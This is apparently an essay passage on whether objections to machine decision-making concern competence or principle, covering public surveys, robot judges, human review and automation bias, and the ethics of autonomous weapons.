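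In later studies, Bigman and Gray told participants how a medical or military decision turned out. Even when it turned out well, participants thought it less acceptable for a machine to have made it. But one good result doesn't show that the decider is competent, since a drunk surgeon may also save a patient. The last study came closer to stipulating competence by presenting the machine as having more expertise. This reduced the aversion, but only when the researchers made the machine's advantage especially obvious. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion.

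### Which jobs people would hand over

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School separated the two objections more directly in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was then and again for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and for less money.

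The public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with existing AI and 58 per cent with the imagined AI. About 12 per cent stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant, however good the AI was. The remaining 30 per cent or so are harder to interpret. HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) mentions bakers and nuclear reactor operators among the jobs people were ambivalent about. Someone might hesitate to automate the reactor operator's job because a machine that is better on average could still cause a rare disaster. That is a worry about competence, but it doesn't explain the ambivalence about bakers.

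The paper measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about it, lists clergy at 5.91, childcare workers at 5.86, marriage and family therapists at 5.64 and file clerks at 2.17. Administrative law judges and other hearing officers, who in the United States hear appeals from people an agency has refused benefits, scored 5.62. The public seems to object to automating them almost as strongly as it does to automating clergy. Athletes scored 5.52, probably for a different reason. A motorbike already beats every sprinter, but a race is pointless unless people run it, much as Kuflik's crossword is pointless unless a person solves it.

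The rise from 30 to 58 per cent is good evidence that many objections depend on performance, but the measurement has weaknesses. The imagined AI was cheaper as well as better, so some people may have changed their answer because of the price. Respondents also rated the same job twice, which may have suggested that their answer ought to change. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, so the small differences between clergy, therapists and judges mean very little. The questions were also about whole occupations, and a person could be happy for a machine to make a hearing officer's decisions and still not want the officer to lose her job. HBS Working Knowledge reports that about 94 per cent of respondents favoured using current AI to help people with their work.

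### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

An earlier experiment avoided some of these problems by asking about particular decisions. In 2024 Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson had 9,000 people choose whether a human or an algorithm should approve a loan or decide on a defendant's release before trial. In this conjoint experiment, they varied several features of the options at random to measure how much each affected people's choices. According to *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs*, in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, people leaned towards the human by 4.3 percentage points for the loan and 7.6 for pretrial release when performance was equal.

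Those gaps are fairly small, and choices differed more according to people's general beliefs about who is better at the job. For pretrial release, 56 per cent of those who believed that algorithms outperform people chose the algorithm, while 63 per cent of those who believed the opposite chose the human. Search Engine Journal concludes that the preference for humans follows from beliefs about competence. The preference could also shape the beliefs, since someone who dislikes the idea of an algorithm jailing people may readily believe that algorithms are bad at it.

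*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* seems to point in the opposite direction. In two studies covering four uses of AI, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's result if only a minority of people have firm objections. But people are not very good at predicting what would change their minds, and they can say "nothing would" to express how strongly they feel.

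Direct survey questions about principles have a similar problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured agreement with principles such as never letting machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone may agree because machines make mistakes. The paper acknowledges that testing whether this is their reason would require questions that vary how well the weapons perform.

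### Risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, did not tell people how well the machines performed, but they did ask what was wrong with them. Their 589 US participants considered 100 things that people might do with AI or to it. Each participant saw 12, ticked which of five descriptions applied, and rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7. These are some of the results, with the percentage of people who ticked each description:

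| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Driving a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
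| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 27% | 25% | 52% |

Nearly everyone thought both the driverless car and the sentencing program were risky, yet they found the car much more acceptable. They were also far less likely to call the car dishonest or unnatural. Fear of mistakes is therefore probably not the only reason people object to machine sentencing.

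Eriksson and colleagues could predict 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability between the 100 items using all five descriptions, and 69.6 per cent using only risk and benefit. Because the descriptions overlap, these figures don't show that about 70 per cent of the public's objections are about competence and the rest about values. People tended to see little benefit in whatever struck them as unnatural, and "risky" could cover moral dangers as well as mistakes. Participants who disliked a use may also have ticked every negative description. To guard against this, the researchers gave equal weight to the descriptions ticked by people who accepted a use and by people who rejected it. They could then predict only 46.6 per cent of the variation.

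The reasons people give also vary with the job. In *Why (not) use AI?*, 91 per cent of the reasoning about an AI that provides IT support concerned costs and benefits. Appeals to a rule about what is right made up 30 per cent of the reasoning about an AI primary-school teacher and 22 per cent for an AI lawyer.

### Robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which a large sample of Americans read short accounts of a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a sentencing. The accounts varied in whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision came with reasons people could understand. Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer.

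Hearings and reasons people could understand narrowed this gap, and in some comparisons closed it. But a hearing made human judges seem fairer too. The gap closed when the algorithm offered something the human judge did not, such as a hearing in a case that a person would have decided without one. Adding hearings could help a benefits agency, where families may never meet the official who refuses them. It would help less with sentencing, because defendants already get a hearing.

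The researchers also found that beliefs about how accurate the decision was, and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case, explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether the judge understood the person or let them have their say. This counts somewhat against the assumption that the public shares Susienka's concern with recognition. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary the algorithm's accuracy, so they could not check whether a more accurate one would seem fairer.

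*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This arrangement removed the fairness gap even when the judge hardly scrutinised the recommendation. White and conservative participants saw it as just as fair as a human judge, while among Black liberals the gap only narrowed.

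This reaction is hard to defend on grounds of either competence or moral values. A judge who barely looks will catch few mistakes, and she has not made the decision her own in the way Susienka thinks respect requires. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a person's nominal oversight makes a flawed program look legitimate.

### Making rules and enforcing them

People may mind less if a machine only enforces moral rules that somebody else made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues tested this in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), using stories about companies that could make more money by acting unethically. In one, a shoe company put either an AI or an executive in charge of checking that it made its shoes ethically. Participants read that both had completed the same ethical training and would do the same work. The 259 people whose answers the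 researchers kept were slightly more willing to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Among 396 Australian students, the AI had a similar advantage for milk and T-shirts.

The researchers attributed this to suspicion of people's motives. In a version about a bank, 299 participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.36 out of 7 and the AI's at 3.02. The stories encouraged this suspicion by mentioning that executives' pay depended on profits, so they don't show that people would prefer an AI to an official with nothing to gain.

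In a fifth experiment, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9, close to even, when the job was to enforce outside standards the company had already accepted, but 34.5 when the job was to decide what the standards should be.

People may have favoured Everett because they thought he would be better at ethics, since the question was about who would get better results. Their answers therefore give only uncertain support to Moor's view that computers may serve our values but should not choose them. Competence is hard to separate from values here because people disagree about what good moral judgment is. In four studies described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Myers and Everett found that people expect AI advisers to be more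 utilitarian (readier to accept harm to a few for the greater good) and distrust advisers who reason that way. A person who thinks utilitarians get moral questions wrong would call such an adviser incompetent.

### Do participants believe what researchers tell them?

In a study's results, people who doubt a machine's competence can look like they object on principle. Suppose a researcher tells you that a program sentences burglars better than any judge, but you remember reading about COMPAS, wonder who measured this and how, and answer as if the program were slightly worse than a judge.

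Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence that participants do hold on to their earlier beliefs. They told some of their 601 participants that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put money ahead of ethics, which should have made the two look about equally suspect. Participants became more suspicious of both, but they still rated the human's ulterior motives higher (5.34) than the AI's (4.84).

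Someone may also believe that a machine is excellent in general but not expect it to be right about them. *Machines and Your Morals* reports four experiments in which people's acceptance of AI that scores moral character depended on how good they expected the scores to be. They doubted the scores partly because they saw themselves as morally unusual. A burglar who thinks this way may say that he wants a judge to consider him as an individual. This sounds like Susienka's objection, but the burglar is worried that the program will get him wrong.

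Friis and Riley's 12 per cent may therefore overstate how many jobs people would protect on principle. It could also be an underestimate, because people lose nothing by accepting an imaginary machine. Friis and Riley did not ask people about automating their own jobs, and Riley told HBS Working Knowledge that people may be less comfortable once automation happens.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking participants how often they think the machine would be wrong, and looking separately at those who accept the stated figure. They could also let people see the machine work. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI to make resuscitation decisions for them in case they later became unable to decide. Participants agreed with 86.7 per cent of its choices. One role they imagined for it was as a proxy whose decisions a person would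 have to approve. The motive for requiring approval is still unclear, since the person might be there to catch the roughly 13 per cent of choices that participants disagreed with.

### What public opinion can settle

Even a perfect survey would show only what people think, and they may be wrong. Their objections may partly reflect unfamiliarity, and Huq suspects these attitudes will fade. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of its uses, although people who like AI are also likely to use it more.

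Following public opinion would also affect workers unevenly. According to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, the occupations people want to protect tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. A government that automated only what the public approved of would leave many lower-paid workers exposed to automation.

Still, courts have good reasons to care what people think of them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they regard it as fair. If machine sentencing led more people to break the law, that would be a real harm, even if they were wrong to think it unfair. Public opinion also bears on Estlund's requirement that authority be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, but a survey of objections doesn't show which ones are reasonable.

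The burglar's own feelings matter too. If he finds it humiliating to be sentenced by a machine, he suffers that humiliation on top of his two years in prison, whether or not the court has wronged him. A court could reduce it by giving him a proper hearing and reasons he can follow. But having a judge glance at the program's answer and read it out would probably reduce it too, so a court that relied on satisfaction surveys would have little reason to make the judge read his file.

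## Does human review of machine decisions meet either concern?

In *human review*, a machine proposes or makes a decision and a person can approve, change or reverse it. It is the usual compromise because it seems to provide both someone to catch the machine's mistakes, for people who worry about competence, and someone to take responsibility for the result, for people who worry about dignity or accountability. But review can meet one concern without meeting the other. An inspector who checks one benefit claim in ten may discover a faulty rule, even though no person sees most families' claims. A judge who carefully considers every burglar's file may take full responsibility for the sentences and still make them worse.

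### When a second look helps

A reviewer makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more of the machine's errors than she adds by reversing decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors she corrects, and *s* the share of right decisions she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors when:

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

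Suppose an official reviews 10,000 claims. She corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and spoils 3 per cent of the right ones. With these invented figures, the effect of her work depends on how good the program is:

| Program's errors | Errors she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 |

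The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but she reduces the errors of the worst program and more than doubles those of the best. A better program leaves her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions that she might wrongly overturn. With her rates, review stops helping once the program is wrong less than about 7 per cent of the time.

The table gives all errors equal weight. An agency that thinks wrongful refusals are much worse than wrongful payments could have the reviewer check only refusals and either uphold them or change them to grants.

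### What people and machines achieve together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores.

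The average hides a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

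Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If so, reviewers are most useful when the machine is worse than they are, which is also when there is least reason to let it decide.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the work for generative AI, mostly language models, using AI agents to find and extract results from 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The exact figures are uncertain because only 171 of the 1,955 results address the second comparison and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. But the papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, which makes the agreement between the two analyses more convincing.

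Medical trials show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which doctors who could use a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors who couldn't scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which the model did help doctors, but doctors with the model still did not reliably beat the model alone.

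In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions, then answer again after seeing the answers and sources given by a program called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers, so working with the program seems to have clearly helped them.

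The result looks different if we treat the doctors as reviewers of CORA. The study's figures imply that CORA was right in about 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors ended up right in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 where CORA was right. So although doctors would do better with CORA than without it, a hospital that already had CORA would lose accuracy by letting them overrule it. The questions came from exams, though, and a doctor can notice things about a real patient that aren't in an exam question.

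### Automation bias

Reviewers also fail by agreeing too readily. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to question it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and that of very experienced ones from 82 to 46. Twelve of the later 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than a hospital should tolerate, so the experiment is better evidence of how badly people can be misled than of how often they are.

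A machine's errors can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to spot them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them were free to ignore the chatbot's advice. Doctors who received advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received sound advice.

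Sources can mislead people as well as help them. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if CORA's citations seemed irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23 if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Officials are therefore likely to approve many refusals if they can do so with one click but must write a page of reasons to reverse one.

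Better design can reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw advice with planted errors. Those who also saw a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on assessments by three other models, scored 7.6 points higher. But part of the improvement came from these models checking the first one, so the result does little to show that human vigilance is enough.

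John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that tools are dangerous when they are reliable enough for people to stop watching but not reliable enough to go unwatched. People stay alert when a tool fails often, because they don't trust it, and their inattention does little harm when a tool almost never fails. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues therefore advised waiting for tools that are significantly better than people, or dividing the job so that the machine handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people have real work to do on the rest. They also allowed some use of clearly imperfect tools that supply information people lack, as long as people use them with great care.

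The argument explains why having a human reviewer does not justify using a mediocre program. It is less clear that the program must be *much* better than people. If officials approve everything a slightly better program proposes, claimants still get slightly better decisions than the officials would have made. Zerilli and colleagues need a further reason to require a wide margin, such as rare disasters that an attentive person would have prevented, or the gradual loss of officials' skill.

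### Policies that rely on the reviewer

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can reliably oversee algorithms, and Green found that the evidence does not support this. People follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and tended to be harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score.

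Green also finds that human review can make matters worse by reassuring people. An agency can praise a program for being more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about the program's errors by pointing out that the staff check it. If officials must constantly correct a program, Green argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Some evidence goes against Green's view. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of staff who used a risk score to screen calls about child welfare. The staff caught many of the score's errors. They could look at other information and override the score, and they had experience of making such decisions without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were simply copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Human review can therefore work, but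 an agency should not assume that it does.

Before an agency adopts a program, Green would require it to justify using the program at all, produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and win public approval. These requirements are a sensible response to doubts about competence, and they make senior officials answer for their choice, but they do not ensure that a person will consider any particular family's case.

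### Blame without control

A reviewer gives the public somebody to hold responsible, but perhaps the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

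One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Two junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, had to fly by hand while alarms sounded. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion more than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

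The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish doesn't deny it. But she objects that engineers and managers had divided control of the plane between people and software, while the rules and the press left responsibility with the pilots. Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the Therac-25 accidents, the press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned.

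Green describes a case closer to that of the benefits agency. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective was among those disciplined. But the chief himself had chosen to use the system, and he had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Human review can weaken accountability. If an official has two minutes for each file and misses a program's mistake, the affected family may learn her name but never hear of the director who set her workload. She should answer for carelessness she could have avoided, but the director should answer for the conditions that made careful work impossible.

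### A signature without a judgment

In some systems, a human reviewer seems to be in charge but a machine has full control. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) call this "skeuomorphic humanity" in *Strange Loops*. They warn that people who misunderstand who decided their case lose a proper chance to contest it, and that voters can't debate whether to automate a decision if they don't know it has already been automated.

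*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, shows how awkward this can become. Joseph Pintarich had asked the tax office to cancel about A$335,000 of interest on his debt. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter over a deputy commissioner's name saying that the office would accept a lump sum that included the interest. Pintarich paid on time. The official had never read the letter or meant to cancel any interest, and the office later cancelled only a small part of it.

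Pintarich lost. Lian reported for the website Accountants Daily that the majority held there had been no decision because there had been no "mental process" of reaching a conclusion. One judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought a person can sometimes make a decision without explicit thought, and that nothing had warned Pintarich that this letter was not a decision.

The majority's view matches the moral idea that a decision takes more than a signature, but it let the office go back on its own letter and harmed the man who had relied on it. An agency should stand by what it sends out whether or not anyone thought about it, and the citizen should also be able to complain about the lack of thought.

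### When the decision is the reviewer's own

A judge can adopt a machine's sentence and still make the decision her own, as Susienka requires, if she would have refused to sign had the file given her reason to. That takes at least three things:

- **Time.** An official who reviews 200 claims in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be enough to check savings against a fixed limit, but it is not enough to judge whether a family faces exceptional hardship.
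- **Information.** A judge who sees only "two years" and a risk score can approve the machine but can't assess the burglar. She needs his file and what he has to say, and she has to understand the reasons offered for the sentence well enough to reject them.
- **Authority.** European guidance quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues asks for a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision". Formal authority is worth little if her manager treats every reversal as a mistake.

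Frequent disagreement with a program is a poor measure of whether human review is real, because an attentive reviewer will rarely disagree with an excellent program. Some of the policies Green examined still treat it as a sign of real review. An agency could learn more by planting errors in some files and seeing whether the reviewer notices them.

Even a conscientious judge may find a machine's proposed sentence of two years reasonable mainly because she saw that figure first. Prosecutors' proposals can influence her in the same way, and we don't conclude that the prosecutor passed the sentence. To limit the machine's influence, she could write down her own sentence before seeing its proposal. Green cites evidence that forming a preliminary view first can improve people's use of algorithms, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed a diagnostic system in which the doctor and the AI assess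 each case independently before the AI combines their views. But a judge who does this has done the whole job herself, so the court gets a second opinion and saves no time.

### As the machine improves

Suppose an official and a program are each right 90 per cent of the time about whether a family qualifies, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the official loses nothing on average by following her own view. If the program improves to 99 per cent and she doesn't, it will be right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. Whenever she overrides it without some special reason, she will probably be wrong, at the family's or the public's expense.

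The moral case for giving the burglar a responsible judge has not changed. But his judge now has a problem if she studies the file and thinks 18 months would be fairer than the program's two years. She is probably wrong if she imposes 18 months. Deferring to the program would be a responsible decision, much like a doctor's decision to trust a specialist, but then she can't honestly tell the burglar that she thinks he deserves two years.

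A court could limit the damage from a judge's mistakes by letting her depart from the program only when she can name a fact it didn't have, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. That would preserve most of the program's accuracy, but without such a fact she would have to sign sentences she disagreed with. Or the court could let her shorten sentences but never lengthen them. The burglar would then never serve extra time because of her mistakes, but his neighbours might be at greater risk if she released him too early.

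Dividing the work between people and machines avoids part of the conflict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this is only a correlation. A benefits agency could let the program check income and savings, without officials repeating the sums, so that officials have more time to decide hardship claims themselves. This works as long as officials judge hardship at least as well as the program does. Once the program judges it better, reserving those claims for officials will reduce accuracy, however carefully they decide.

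## Are autonomous weapons wrong because they make mistakes or because they are machines?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, used this definition in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). A drone doesn't count if a remote pilot fires its missiles. Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself, comes much closer to meeting the definition, as does the Phalanx gun, which American warships use against incoming missiles.

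Human review is harder to arrange in a battle than in a court. Heyns points out that a supervisor may have the power to override a weapon but no time to do so, because the machine acts far faster than a person can think. He regards such a weapon as autonomous in practice.

### Can a machine obey the law of war?

The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers, within limits. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics say machines can't follow either rule.

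Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, sets out the technical case in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), drawing on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Sensors can detect a person but can't reliably tell a fighter from a farmer, and nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could code. A soldier may also realise that some insurgents are burying their dead, or that somebody has forced a child to carry a rifle, where a machine would detect only armed people. On proportionality, Noel Sharkey argues that software might solve the easy problem of which bomb would kill the fewest children in a school beside the target, but that the hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth bombing at all.

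The rules themselves need interpreting. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro describes the Red Cross's guidance on what counts as direct participation. The person's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. This guidance is of little use to anyone who can't tell whether a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb or mending a pipe.

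Some of this criticism is out of date. A current AI model can usually recognise a funeral in a clear photograph and discuss the Red Cross's guidance sensibly. But a small drone's camera may produce poor images, and an enemy may be trying to fool it. The inconsistency that *Humanity's First Exam* found even in the best models would be intolerable in a weapon used in a town.

Difficulty telling civilians from fighters might matter much less at sea, where a gun that fires only at incoming missiles is unlikely to encounter civilians. Heyns thought a machine might comply with the law if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but not if it had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Doubts about competence are therefore a better argument for strictly limiting where armies use these weapons than for banning them all.

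### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the weapon's software that would check each planned attack against the law and the commander's orders, and block any they prohibited. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first, whereas Arkin's robot could risk going closer and waiting until somebody fired at it. Heyns grants that robots would not act out of panic or revenge, and that they don't rape.

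Arkin asks only that the machine do better than the average soldier. According to Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, his view of that soldier rests mainly on a 2006 US Army medical study from the Iraq War. In that study, troops admitted to a large number of war crimes, had seen others that nobody reported, and often didn't know what a war crime was. This is good evidence that the human standard is low, but it doesn't show that any machine meets it. Even a machine that feels no hatred will carry out a massacre if its commander programs it to, whereas some soldiers would refuse.

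If Arkin is right, however, the competence-based argument supports autonomous weapons. Suppose that soldiers at checkpoints mistakenly kill six civilians for every 10,000 cars they stop, and that a machine would kill two. A ban would then lead to four more civilian deaths for every 10,000 cars. Heyns reports the view that states might even have a duty to use such machines, much as some human rights groups have said that armies should use "smart" bombs where they have them. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) concludes only that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing the weapons and not to ban them yet.

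Asaro replies that a machine with better judgment could advise a person instead of replacing one. He adds that soldiers who operate a weapon remotely are out of danger, so they have less reason to panic. This weakens Arkin's case considerably, because the machine at the checkpoint has to outperform a calm operator with the same cameras. But Asaro too quickly says that the machine could "just as easily" be an adviser. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better than people at a task, adding a person usually made the results worse. An enemy can also jam the radio link between the operator and the weapon, which is one reason armies want autonomy.

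*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that the case for more humane machines is too idealised, and that killing by machine can become routine and erode the restraint of the people who order it. Governments may also go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers, a possibility Heyns takes seriously. If machines halved civilian deaths in each war but governments fought twice as many wars, the total number of civilian deaths would stay the same. This objection is based on values, because it would remain even if the weapons made no mistakes, and better weapons might strengthen it. But it rests on a prediction about governments, and it also applies to remotely piloted drones.

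### Would a perfect weapon still wrong its target?

Heyns distinguished two questions about autonomous weapons: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" He thought that if the answer to the second was no, nothing could justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". He developed the argument in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) and *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). The argument covers not only civilians but also enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill.

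Part of Heyns's case is about deliberation. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and he and Asaro both think a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. Someone who programs a weapon makes that decision in advance, about hypothetical people. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which is widely seen as violating the right to life because the judge can't consider whether the particular defendant should die. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court overturned the law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

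It is less clear how much deliberation a killing needs. Asaro demands an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. Yet a gun crew shelling a wood doesn't consider any particular soldier in it. Heyns asks only for deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack. He allows that people might keep "meaningful human control" by programming a weapon and having a real chance to override it. A commander who studies a stretch of sea, releases a weapon there for an hour and can recall it has probably deliberated as much as the officer who ordered the shelling. Heyns's requirement therefore rules out far fewer weapons than Asaro's.

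Heyns also argues from mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. At present an attack has to be lawful and a person has to be willing to carry it out, but an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement.

But if the best human pilot would have spared the bomber, a machine that decided equally well would spare it too. Heyns's fear about loss of life is therefore partly a worry about competence. The machine's victims would still lose the hope of appealing to another human being, much as the burglar would lose his chance of mercy from a judge. Heyns admits that in modern war many people have no real chance to make such an appeal.

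According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought existing objections to autonomous weapons depended too much on the shortcomings of machines, and they wanted one that better technology could not remove. Something seems wrong with sending a soldier to war if he enlists because he hates the enemy's race, even if he only ever kills people he may lawfully kill. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine can't kill for the right reasons either, because it can't act for reasons at all.

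*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes this argument. The disagreement depends largely on whether an autonomous weapon is more like a soldier or a bullet. We don't object that a bullet has no reasons, because we ask about the reasons of whoever fired it. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses whom to kill. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine sophisticated enough to spare children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine doesn't. They would still weigh that objection against the children's lives, and they allow that autonomous weapons could be justified if they were much better than soldiers.

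### Bombs and mines do not recognise their victims either

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, says that autonomous weapons would kill without understanding the value of a human life and reduce people to data points. This resembles Susienka's argument that a machine can't show a defendant recognition respect. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, notes that some governments have made the dignity argument at the UN.

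The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher is the main critic of this appeal to dignity. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher objects to using "dignity" as a name for the whole of morality or to express revulsion. He thinks dignity belongs to individuals and stands for a few basic rights, such as the right to a minimum quality of life and the right not to be severely humiliated. Autonomous weapons could violate these rights if civilians lived in constant dread of them, but so could piloted drones. Birnbacher doesn't accept that a machine's decision to kill is demeaning in itself.

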